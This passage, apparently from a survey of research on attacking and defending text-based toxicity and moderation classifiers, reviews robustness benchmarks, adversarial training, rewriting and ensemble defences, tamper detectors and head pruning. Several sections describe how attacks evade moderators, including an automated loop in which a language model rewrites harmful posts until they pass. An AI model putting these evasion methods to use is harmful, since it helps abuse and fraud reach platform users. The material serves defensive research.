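These models are now dated, but the table shows that ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict robustness. ELECTRA had the best score on GLUE and the second worst on AdvGLUE. The filter puts BERT and RoBERTa at a similar disadvantage in this comparison. On film reviews, BERT scored well below the 50% that guessing would give, as one would expect on a set made largely of texts that had already fooled another copy of it. The filter can't explain ELECTRA's low score, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the set exposes weaknesses common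 to different architectures.

TCAB, the collection by Asthana and colleagues, is about 300 times larger, with 1,504,607 altered texts. It contains every successful attack by twelve methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet across six datasets of sentiment and abuse. It is meant to help defenders identify attacks. Asthana and colleagues expect many attackers to use public code instead of inventing their own methods, in which case defenders may be able to tell from the alterations which attack was used.

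Their baseline system looks for odd punctuation, improbable wording and unusual activity inside the target model. On average, it distinguished altered texts from unaltered ones with 91.7% accuracy and identified the attack with 66.7% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing. Detection accuracy is less useful if altered posts are rare. If 100 posts in 10,000 were altered and the system correctly classified 91.7% of each kind, it would flag 92 altered posts and 822 unaltered ones, so nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

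TCAB is a poor test of robustness because nobody filtered out the invalid attacks. Crowdworkers checked a sample of 5,581 texts and found that the original label still held for 81% of the abusive texts but only 51% of the sentiment texts. A model whose prediction differs from TCAB's label for a film review may well be correct. The limit of 500 queries per text also affected which attacks the dataset includes. TextFooler succeeded on only 51% of IMDB reviews, probably because it needs more than 1,000 queries for a review of average length.

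### Hand-written functional tests

Researchers can also build a benchmark from a list of things a model should be able to do. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They listed 59 abilities and kept 29 that they could test with clear labels. Each of the 29 has its own functional test, which in software engineering means a test that checks one behaviour of a program without examining its internal workings.

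HateCheck has 3,728 short English texts. Most come from templates that repeat a sentence for seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators labelled each text, and Röttger and colleagues removed any text where fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates.

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, five of them with altered spellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. In these contrasts, a small edit changes the correct label, so the model's verdict should change too, whereas an attack edits a text without changing its correct label. A model that flags everything would fail all the contrasts, even though no attack could evade it.

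Two of the tests use negation. A negative word makes the statement hateful in one, as when someone denies that a group's lives matter, and harmless in the other, as when someone says that no member of the group deserves to die. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, trained on different datasets, and two commercial services. The results, from December 2020 and January 2021, are the percentages of statements that each classified correctly.

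| Texts | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation makes the text hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negation makes the text harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless texts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Whole set | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Perspective scored 96.4% on the first test but 3.8% on the second, which suggests that it was responding to the words around the negation and mostly ignoring the negation itself. SiftNinja's 96.2% doesn't show that it handled negation well either, because it let almost everything through. Overall accuracy hides these problems. Since 68.8% of the texts are hateful, a program that flagged every text would have scored higher than both BERT models.

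The templates can also be used to compare a model's accuracy across groups, because the sentences are the same apart from the name of the group. The BERT model trained on the Davidson data classified 35% of the template texts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups, so the name must have caused the difference. Perspective classified about 80% of the texts correctly for every group.

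Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a test shows only that a model lacks the weakness being tested. Their texts average nine words, and each makes a single point with no conversation around it, so real posts can be harder to classify. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten other languages, with 27 tests for most of them. It adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script and leaves out tests that have no equivalent in most of the languages, such as those for reclaimed slurs.

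### People writing against a model

Writers who see how a model responds can find weaknesses that nobody thought to list in advance. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a web platform for this. A writer enters a text meant to fool the model and sees its verdict at once. Other people then check the writer's label. After each round, researchers train a stronger model on the new examples and the writers start again. Researchers measure a model's robustness by the share of verified attempts that fool it.

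Kiela and colleagues wanted to replace benchmarks that quickly became too easy for models. GLUE's creators had considered it beyond the methods of the time, yet models reached the top of its scale within a year. In an earlier project on inference between sentences, crowdworkers wrote examples to fool a model over several rounds. Models that scored over 90% on ordinary datasets could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds. But good examples became expensive to collect, since fewer than one in ten attempts fooled the model in the later rounds.

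Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, applied the method to hate speech. They started with a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 texts from eleven existing datasets. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries. From the second round on, half of the entries were contrasts, in which an annotator changed an earlier entry just enough to reverse its label. The share of entries that the current model misclassified fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

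It is hard to tell how much of this fall came from better models. The annotators became more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement. But the first round had no contrasts, and annotators wrote the later ones without seeing the model's predictions, so part of the fall between the first two rounds may only reflect this change in procedure.

Scores on the saved test sets are better evidence. They are macro F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed hate and false alarms. On the last round's test set, the original model scored 60.9 and the final one 76.0. On the first round's set, the original model scored only 44.8 because the writers had aimed those entries at it, whereas the later models scored higher on that set than on the other three.

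The final model also scored 95% on HateCheck, up from 60% for the original. Vidgen and colleagues note that their second-round guidance to annotators targeted weaknesses similar to those in HateCheck. They found 21 entries that matched HateCheck texts, ignoring capitals and punctuation. So few matches could hardly explain the 35-point rise, but training on the same kinds of difficulty could explain much of it. The model's 76.0 on fresh adversarial entries is a more cautious estimate of its performance on difficult posts, though the two measures differ.

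### Alterations from real online writing

Paid writers may not alter text the way people on social media do, so Ye, Le and Lee (2023) collected misspellings that people had really used for *NoisyHate*. They took toxic comments from the Civil Comments platform and used a BERT model to find the word that contributed most to each comment's toxicity score. They replaced that word with a variant from social media, which they found with an algorithm that groups words by sound and spelling.

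This gave 2,120 sentences. Crowdworkers compared each altered sentence with the original, pointed out the changed word and judged whether a person could plausibly have written it that way. Ye and colleagues discarded the sentences in which the workers couldn't find the changed word, which left 1,707, and then kept the 1,339 that the workers rated highly. The workers were most likely to accept variants in which capital letters highlight a second word inside the first, a kind of wordplay that attack algorithms don't usually produce.

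At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective detected 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the versions in which people had misspelled one word. RoBERTa detected the most originals, at 91.5%, but Perspective detected the most misspelled versions, followed by BERT at 55.7%.

NoisyHate uses misspellings that real users invented, but it is less natural than this suggests because the researchers inserted them into other people's comments. They also chose the variants at random, whereas someone trying to evade a filter would keep the ones that worked. Because every sentence in the set is toxic, it can't be used to distinguish a more robust model from one that simply flags more text.

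### Tests that adapt to the model

People revise blocked posts and try again, which a fixed test set doesn't reproduce. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba, automates this process. Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 Chinese texts that platforms' moderation missed and users later reported, and grouped them into 229 clusters by meaning and kind of alteration. The texts cover abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures users elsewhere.

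For each cluster, a language model rewrites all the texts using one shared strategy. The moderation model under test then passes or blocks each rewrite. The language model also compares each rewrite with the original and gives a score c from 0 to 1 for how recognisable the harmful intent remains. The strategy's score is the average of b × c over the cluster, where b is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if the moderation model blocks it. The language model then examines the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if its score is higher. This continues for twelve rounds.

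Suppose a cluster has three texts. Two pass, with c values of 0.9 and 0.3, and the moderator blocks the third. The strategy scores (0.9 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.4. The published success rate counts only texts that pass with c of at least 0.5, so here it would be one in three.

Seven leading language models, each acting as a moderator, missed 38.4% of the original texts on average. After twelve rounds of rewriting, the average attack success rate against them was 80.3%, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. All of the original texts had already evaded moderation once, so 38.4% is not an ordinary miss rate. But each moderator had the same instructions before and after the rewriting, so lenient instructions can't explain the increase.

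The success rate also depends heavily on the model that does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the rewriter used in the main experiments, had a success rate of 73.0%. Qwen3-32B reached 39.9% and GPT-5.5 only 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused most requests or produced harmless text. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the texts before any rewriting, so twelve rounds of rewriting with Qwen added less than three points. A low score on such a test can mean that the moderator is strong or that the attacker is weak.

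Jian and colleagues describe their 80.3% success rate as a conservative lower bound, but their check with human readers doesn't establish this. The readers found no harmful intent in 16% of the rewrites that the benchmark would count as successes, and excluding these would lower the rate by 13 points. The readers also recognised harmful intent in 77% of the rewrites that passed the moderator but scored below 0.5, which the benchmark counts as failures. Counting that 77% as successes would offset the 13 points only if these low-scoring rewrites made up about 17% of all texts, and failures of every kind made up only 19.7%.

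The attack's rewriting process also used the moderators' reason for each verdict, which most users don't get. The benchmark contains no harmless texts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### Why fixed sets age

A fixed test set measures the weaknesses of the models used to select its examples. AdvGLUE kept a machine-generated attack only if it fooled BERT and RoBERTa, which excluded attacks that would fool only a newer kind of model. As models change, such a set can become easier even if the new models have weaknesses of their own.

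Published examples can also end up in training data. Wang and colleagues keep AdvGLUE's test set hidden and ask researchers to submit their models to a server, but the original sentences come from public GLUE data that may already be in a model's training data. HateCheck's texts are public. When Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered sentences from earlier papers to Perspective in 2022, the scores had risen from between 0.07 and 0.27 to between 0.55 and 0.88. As with the phrases from 2017, outsiders can't tell whether training on such examples caused the increase.

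A more basic limitation would remain even if a set stayed secret. Robust accuracy is the share of texts that a model classifies correctly however an attacker alters them within the rules. For n texts, with A(x) again as the allowed alterations and y(x) as the correct label, it is

R = (1/n) Σ_x min over x' in A(x) of 1[f(x') = y(x)]

where the last term is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A single wrong verdict anywhere in A(x) makes the minimum 0. A benchmark tries only one or a few of the alterations in A(x), so its result can't be lower than R if the labels are right. If a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 altered reviews, its robust accuracy on those reviews is at most 80%. A new attack that fools it on 30 of the remaining 80 would lower the limit to 50%. Wrong labels can break this rule, because they count correct verdicts as mistakes.

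In EvoHarmBench, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 of the final rewrites made against each of three moderators and tried them on the other two. The rewrites succeeded 49% to 55% of the time on the other moderators, compared with 72% to 77% on the one they were made for. A fixed benchmark of rewrites made against one moderator would therefore have underestimated another's weakness by roughly 20 points or more.

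### Why researchers still use them

Fixed sets take much less work to run. Testing a moderator once on EvoHarmBench's original texts takes 5,002 verdicts, while twelve rounds take about 60,000, plus the rewriting and comparison. *Learning from the Worst* needed 20 trained annotators over four months. A developer can't repeat that for every new version of a model.

Fixed tests also make differences between models easier to interpret, because when two versions of a model receive the same texts, any difference in their verdicts comes from the models. An adaptive attack gives each version different texts, so the outcome depends partly on how well the search went. Adaptive attacks may also be too strong to separate good models. GPT-5.5 missed 31.7% of EvoHarmBench's original texts and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 37.1%, but after twelve rounds of attack the success rates against them were 73.1% and 73.0%.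 The fixed test shows which model catches more of the evasive posts that people had already written, though it can't show that either is safe against a persistent attacker.

Saving both the texts and the models avoids some of the trade-off. Each round of writing texts to fool a model produces a fixed test set that can be used on later models. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended Dynabench to store the models as well. Researchers upload their model instead of reporting a score, and the platform runs it. When somebody adds a harder test, the platform can also run older models on it, so their results remain comparable with those of newer ones.

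## How much do adversarial training and other defences help?

Adversarial training is the most direct defence: train the classifier on altered texts with their correct labels, so that it learns to classify them properly. In its ideal form, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max over x' in A(x) of L(f_θ(x'), y) ]

where L is the loss and A(x) is again the set of allowed alterations. The inner maximum picks the alteration of each text that hurts the model most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible.

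Adversarial training looks for the change to each input that most increases the model's loss. For images, a few gradient steps on the pixels give a usable estimate. For text, finding that change is the same search problem that every attack faces, and checking every combination of changes is impractical. The worst change can also differ after each update to the model's weights, so earlier results go out of date.

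### Approximating the worst case

The approximation that takes the least compute is to attack the training texts once, add the successful alterations to the training data and train again. All these examples target the old model, so the retrained model may resist them and still fail on alterations that nobody has looked for yet.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) describes A2T, an adversarial training method that attacks the current model again in each round of training. This would be very slow with TextFooler, so A2T uses a faster word-swapping attack. It ranks words by gradient instead of by the effect of deleting each one, and it checks sentence similarity with a smaller model.

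FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) adds a small vector to the embeddings of a text instead of searching over words. It moves that vector a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the result. It uses the gradients from every step to update the weights, so little computation is wasted. The fast gradient method (FGM) is a simpler, related method that takes a single step of fixed length ε along the gradient g, so the added vector is ε g / ‖g‖.

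The table compares rough estimates of the computation needed to train on 11,000 short film reviews for five epochs (full runs through the data). Ordinary training would take 55,000 forward and backward passes. The estimates for attacks assume 166 queries per review, TextFooler's average against BERT on such reviews.

| Approach | Extra computation | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Attack once, then retrain | 1.8 million queries | Real alterations, aimed at the old model |
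| Attack again every epoch | 9.1 million queries with TextFooler, fewer with A2T's attack | Real alterations, aimed at the current model |
| Perturb embeddings, three steps | 110,000 forward and backward passes | Points close to the original words, most of which match no word |

FreeLB takes the least compute during training but may protect least, for the reason shown in the last column. A misspelling can split a word into different tokens, which moves its embeddings much further than the small changes FreeLB makes to them.

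### Results on toxic text

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial training on toxicity models. Their attack, ToxicTrap, combines synonym swaps with misspellings and uses a greedy search. It always tries to get a toxic text classified as benign.

This goal is harder to define for a multilabel classifier, which gives separate yes-or-no answers for insults, threats, obscenity and so on. ToxicTrap succeeds only if the "benign" label is on and every toxic label is off. To guide the search, it adds the benign score to 1 minus the score for each toxic label. Suppose a comment scores 0.1 for benign, 0.9 for insult, 0.7 for obscenity and 0 for three other labels. The total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 3 = 3.5. If a swap changes benign to 0.3, insult to 0.3 and obscenity to 0.6, the total rises to 4.4. The search keeps the swap, but the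 attack must continue because obscenity is still above 0.5.

ToxicTrap succeeded on 98.75% of the toxic Wikipedia comments that a multilabel DistilBERT model had classified correctly. It changed 7% of the words and used 49 queries per comment on average. A BERT model that sorts tweets into benign, offensive and hateful did better, but the attack still succeeded on 72.2%.

Some of these successes are doubtful. In one example, ToxicTrap changed a swear word to "lousy" in a complaint about a concert tour, and the model reclassified the complaint as benign. Many readers would agree with the new label.

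Bespalov and colleagues then retrained the tweet model in two ways and ran new attacks on each version. Recall here is the share of unaltered tweets in each class that the model classified correctly, averaged over the three classes.

| Training | ToxicTrap's success rate | Recall on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 0.710 |
| With examples from ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 0.723 |
| With examples from five other attacks | 6.1% | 0.641 |

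The last row is the more impressive result because the model had not trained on ToxicTrap's examples. But "unseen" overstates the difference, since the five training attacks also swap or misspell words and are built from the same kinds of parts. The success rate also excludes texts that the model misses without any attack, and this model misses more of them. Multiplying recall by the share of attacks that fail gives a rough combined score of 0.64 for the model trained on ToxicTrap and 0.60 for the one trained on other attacks, compared with 0.20 for the original.

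Other studies found much smaller benefits. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, used adversarial training as a baseline on the Stanford film reviews. It raised the share of TextFooler's attacks that failed only from 4.8% to 5.7%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by four points. Chai and colleagues tested adversarial training on a BERT model that classified tweets about news events as rumours or not. The success rate of the strongest of four attacks fell from 75.0% to 63.4%.

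The type of text may explain part of this difference. Toxic tweets often depend on a fairly small set of abusive words, so a model can learn many of the likely substitutes and misspellings. Film reviews and rumours use a wider vocabulary, so an attacker has more options that the training examples don't cover. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in how many adversarial examples they used and how they made them.

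The older paper *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that this vocabulary advantage would last. Its attack needed no access to the target model. The researchers used public data to build a list of 50,000 words associated with toxicity, disguised those words in the test comments, and repeated harmless phrases at the end. BERT's recall on toxic Wikipedia comments fell from 0.91 to 0.60. Training on similarly altered text helped, but it lowered performance on ordinary text. This training also requires the defender to guess the attacker's word list, which the attacker can change at any time.

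In Chai and colleagues' test, a fast defence that perturbs embeddings lowered the strongest attack's success rate only from 75.0% to 72.1%, and made practically no difference to an attack that rephrases text with a language model.

### Do larger models help?

A larger model might resist attacks without special training, or learn more from adversarial examples. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models, with millions to billions of parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as classifying film reviews and detecting spam. Most of their attacks added a short string of tokens to the text, chosen at random or using gradients.

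Without adversarial training, larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so, and models of all sizes remained easy to fool. This agrees with what Belde and colleagues found when they attacked Llama 3 with synonyms. For the same amount of computation, adversarial training improved robustness much more than making the model larger did. However, after adversarial training, larger models generalised faster and better than smaller ones to modified attacks they had not trained on.

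Howe and colleagues also compared how much attackers and defenders gain from extra computation. A model ten times larger needs roughly ten times as much computation to train on each example, but each of the attacker's queries also needs about ten times as much. In some settings neither side gained on the other, and in others the attacker did, so combining scale with adversarial training did not give the defender an overall advantage. The strings these attacks add are usually meaningless, unlike synonym swaps, so the exact trends may not hold for the attacks that matter most in moderation.

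### When robustness is an illusion

A low attack success rate can mean that few adversarial examples exist, or that the attack failed to find them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that badly calibrated scores can cause an attack to miss adversarial examples that do exist. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of its verdicts with a score of 0.9 are correct. Some training methods accidentally make a model extremely overconfident, and a developer can also do this on purpose.

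The easiest way is to multiply every logit by a large number. This never changes a verdict, because the largest logit stays the largest, so the same texts still fool the model. But it destroys the information that guides the attack. The table shows the effect of multiplying the logits by 100 for the earlier review, "a slow and clumsy film with a dull script". The lead is the negative logit minus the positive one, and the last column shows the probability as a computer stores it in the common 32-bit format.

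| Text submitted | Original lead | Original P(negative) | P(negative) after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| "clumsy" deleted | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1 |
| "clumsy" becomes "inelegant" | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1 |
| "dull" also becomes "drab" | −0.12 | 0.47 | 0.000006 |

The adversarial example in the last row still works, but TextFooler can no longer detect that "clumsy" is the most important word or that "inelegant" is a promising substitute, because every intermediate text scores exactly 1. White-box attacks have the same difficulty, since a loss that stays at zero has a gradient of zero. Extreme underconfidence can also hide the differences between scores if the model rounds them, because every text then appears to score 0.50.

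In the adaptive attack, an attacker who can see the logits divides them by a number called the temperature before computing probabilities. Here, a temperature of 100 restores the original scores exactly, and the ordinary attack then works as before. Raina and colleagues found that this kind of rescaling removed the apparent gains in robustness, and they recommend it as a standard part of testing any defence.

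Bad calibration makes some attacks harder in practice, because an attacker who receives only rounded probabilities can't recover the logits. But it doesn't protect against attacks that use only labels or are built on a surrogate model, so it is useful to test a defence against those too. Bespalov and colleagues report lower success rates and higher query counts after adversarial training, but these results would look much the same whether the model had become more robust or its scores had become less informative.

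### Rewriting the text first

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to undo the alteration before it reads the text. A spelling checker is the simplest example. Kurita and colleagues trained a more flexible version that predicts the original word from its damaged letters and the words around it. The surrounding words help show whether "duck" is a disguised swear word or a bird. Their method handled disguised words better than several alternatives but remained vulnerable to added harmless phrases, which contain no damaged words to repair.

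Gupta and colleagues propose ATINTER, a system that learns to repair word swaps. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and saved each intermediate step as well as the final result. They then trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to restore the original from any of these versions. If an attack replaced "clumsy" with "inelegant" and then "dull" with "drab", T5 had to recover the original review from the version with one swap and from the version with both. They also trained it to copy unaltered texts unchanged.

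The table shows the results for BERT on the Stanford film reviews. Each figure is the share of attacks that failed.

| Attack | No defence | With ATINTER |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8% | 24.0% |
| TextBugger | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| BAE | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| PWWS | 13.4% | 22.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| Average | 20.4% | 29.4% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.4 points. It worked best against TextFooler, the attack in its training data, and hardly helped against BAE, which uses BERT to choose substitute words that fit their context well. The gain was far larger on news topics, where the share of TextFooler attacks that failed rose from 18.2% to 73.0%.

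A separate rewriter can also protect classifiers that it was not trained for. Gupta and colleagues placed the rewriter trained for BERT in front of RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT, and the share of TextFooler attacks that failed rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points. However, 75% to 82% of the attacks on these three models still succeeded. Using the rewriter trained on film reviews to protect a BERT news-topic classifier raised the share of failed attacks from 18.2% to 30.8%.

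Making the rewriter larger improved robustness more consistently than making undefended classifiers larger did in Howe and colleagues' study. Averaged over the five methods, the share of attacks on the film-review model that failed rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. But the rewriter has to process every text, and the standard 220-million-parameter version already took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that only retrains the classifier.

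The attacks seem to have run against the rewriter and classifier together, since the average number of queries changed. However, Gupta and colleagues did not test an attack designed to mislead the rewriter. They argue that this would be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's scores. They also recommend separate tests before anyone uses the method for toxic text. That is sensible, because a rewriter that replaces an unusual insult with a more common, milder word would help toxic text evade the classifier.

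### Averaging over many versions

The ensemble defence that Chai and colleagues published in December 2025 uses a language model to rephrase each incoming text several times. Five classifiers then score the original and all the new versions, and the defence combines the scores, so a bad rewrite does less damage than it would if it were the only one.

Suppose an altered harmful text scores 0.20, well below a threshold of 0.5, and four rephrasings score 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.75. The average of all five scores is 0.61, so the system flags the text. The idea is that an adversarial example depends on particular words, and rephrasing usually replaces some of them.

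The full system uses a weighted average. It starts by giving less weight to versions on which the classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose scores vary widely between versions that should mean the same thing. A small neural network then refines the weights. Chai and colleagues train the classifiers and this network in turn on adversarial examples, using separate data for each so that the network does not learn to give classifiers more weight just because they have memorised their training texts.

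They also derive a lower limit on the probability of a correct verdict from a simple average over N rephrasings and the original:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1) δ²]

Here σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. If σ² is 0.04 and δ is 0.2, four rephrasings guarantee at least 80% and nine guarantee at least 90%. But the formula assumes that the scores vary independently and that their expected value is on the correct side of the threshold. If the classifier misclassifies the message's meaning, more rephrasings will repeat the error. The attacker also chose the submitted text for its unusually low score, so it isn't a random draw from the texts with that meaning.

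The table shows attack success rates on the rumour task, calculated over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, and ExplainDrive alters the features that most affect the model's classification, at more than one level of the text.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
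| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| One rewrite by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Rephrasing and averaging, BERT only | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Rephrasing and averaging, five classifiers | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from rewriting the text once. With a single classifier, averaging over several versions adds little, and against TREPAT it does worse than one rewrite. Using five classifiers helps against every attack.

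Adding the learned weights and adversarial training cut the ExplainDrive attack's success rate to 13.2%, although the system had not trained on that attack. The attack succeeded about 15% of the time against the best existing defences, after Chai and colleagues gave them the same number of classifiers and similar extra steps. When they removed adversarial training from their own system, its accuracy under this attack fell from 82.9% to 79.3%. Adversarial training therefore seems more useful as one part of a defence than on its own.

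None of the four attacks was designed to beat averaging. An adaptive attacker could rephrase each candidate in the same way and keep only alterations that lower the average score. This would take the attacker more computation, but the defence also takes a lot. With nine rephrasings and five classifiers, each post requires fifty classifications as well as the rewriting.

### Flagging altered texts

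A platform can also leave the classifier alone and use a second model to detect tampering. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, examined three such detectors, which look for different traces of an attack:

- WDR deletes each word in turn and records how the classifier's logits change. A small model then looks for the pattern that attacks tend to leave, in which removing a substituted word weakens the wrong verdict.
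- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its verdict falls by more than 0.05.
- UAPAD adds the same fixed perturbation to every text and flags those whose label changes. It relies on the fact that most attacks stop as soon as they cross the boundary between classes.

For example, the model classified the altered review, "a slow and inelegant film with a drab script", as positive with a probability of 0.53. If FGWS replaces "inelegant" with "clumsy" and "drab" with "dull", the probability of "positive" falls to 0.06. The drop of 0.47 is far above the threshold of 0.05, so FGWS flags the review.

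On mixtures of equal numbers of original texts and texts altered by PWWS, the detector FGWS was right 80% to 90% of the time in most tests. WDR and UAPAD were as accurate on news topics but less consistent on film reviews. RedHerring tries to make detectors flag texts that the classifier still labels correctly, so that moderators waste time on the warnings and stop trusting them.

The attack finds the word whose deletion affects the classifier most, uses BERT to suggest words that could fit beside it, and inserts one that makes the detector report an attack without changing the classifier's label. If no suggestion works, it keeps the one that brings the detector closest to reporting an attack and moves to the next position. The attacker needs scores from both models, which few outsiders would have.

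The detectors classified most of these texts as untouched before RedHerring altered them. That share then fell by 39 percentage points for WDR and UAPAD and 62 points for FGWS, averaged over four datasets. The classifiers' accuracy rose slightly, because the attack rejected any insertion that led to a wrong label. Short texts were the easiest to attack, since one added word changes them more.

These alarms are only partly false, because someone did alter the texts. The detector is wrong only about whether the classifier was fooled. The alarms still affect moderators, however. Three annotators saw each text with both models' outputs, and their majority view agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring's texts, compared with 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 87% of unaltered texts. These percentages are approximate because there were only 40 texts of each kind.

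Rusert suggests accepting the detector's warning only when the classifier's confidence is below a limit, because ordinary attacks push confidence down and RedHerring leaves it high. With a limit of about 0.9 on news topics, the detector FGWS's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 82.6% on RedHerring's texts but fell from 96.8% to 88.9% on those from PWWS, an ordinary attack. The check depends on good calibration, because an overconfident classifier would exceed the limit on nearly every text and the platform would ignore nearly every warning.

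Adversarial training helped the detectors less. After the detector WDR was trained on texts generated by RedHerring, its accuracy against a new round of the attack on short film reviews rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa as the classifier, and from 2.8% to 11.6% with ALBERT.

### Switching off part of the model

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of toxicity classifiers that make them vulnerable to adversarial examples. BERT has 144 attention heads, which pass information between the tokens of a text. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the loss changed on adversarial examples. If the loss fell, the head had contributed to the errors, and they tried leaving it switched off, which requires no retraining.

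They used Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a dataset of GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups. Their attack follows the gradient in embedding space and then moves to the nearest real tokens. With one head switched off, RoBERTa recovered 70.4 percentage points of accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments. The table compares switching off two heads with retraining. Each cell gives accuracy on altered texts, followed by the percentage-point change in accuracy on ordinary texts.

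| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Two heads switched off | 66.0% (−0.2) | 73.1% (−0.6) | 29.1% (−1.0) | 29.8% (−0.7) |
| FGM training | 42.7% (+0.1) | 69.0% (+0.4) | 35.0% (+0.8) | 38.7% (+0.7) |
| Training on altered texts | 65.8% (−6.1) | 59.1% (−10.9) | 45.3% (+0.5) | 58.9% (+0.2) |

The starting accuracy is almost zero because the test contains only texts that had already fooled the model. For RoBERTa, the test excludes the 67% of the Jigsaw sample on which the attack failed. The figures for FGM come from its best epoch. On Jigsaw, RoBERTa's accuracy on altered comments dropped from 69.0% after one epoch of FGM to 12.4% after two.

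Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the best defence depends on the dataset. On Jigsaw, the models rely heavily on one head, so switching it off has a large effect. On ToxiGen, they rely on many heads, and training on altered texts works better than switching heads off.

But the Jigsaw result is much less useful for moderation than it appears. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments in the attacked sample were toxic, and the attack fooled RoBERTa on 2,415. At least three-quarters of those must have been harmless comments that the attack caused the model to label toxic. Switching off a head that detects toxicity corrects this kind of mistake because the model then labels fewer comments toxic.

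Another experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the share of toxic texts in the test data and measured the effect of switching off two heads in RoBERTa.

| Toxic share of the test texts | Accuracy gained on altered texts | Accuracy lost on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 30% | 67.6 points | 10.9 points |
| 50% | 48.6 points | 19.5 points |
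| 70% | 29.6 points | 27.9 points |
| 90% | 9.9 points | 36.9 points |

These figures lie almost on straight lines. Extending the lines to a test with only toxic texts gives a gain of less than one point on altered texts and a loss of about 41 points on ordinary ones. So the defence would barely help catch disguised toxic comments, and it would miss many unaltered ones. BERT shows the same pattern on Jigsaw. The ToxiGen results are more encouraging, with implied gains on toxic texts of about 13 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa.

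The study also tested Llama Guard 2, Meta's moderation model with 8 billion parameters. A direct attack using its gradients succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. Switching off one of its 1,024 heads raised accuracy on altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure whether this lowered accuracy on ordinary text. In all these tests, they reused texts made against the original models. An adaptive attacker would attack the modified model, which might rely on other heads that are just as vulnerable.

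### Proofs instead of tests

Every result so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a defined set alters the classifier's decision on a given text, so even a stronger attack limited to those changes would fail.

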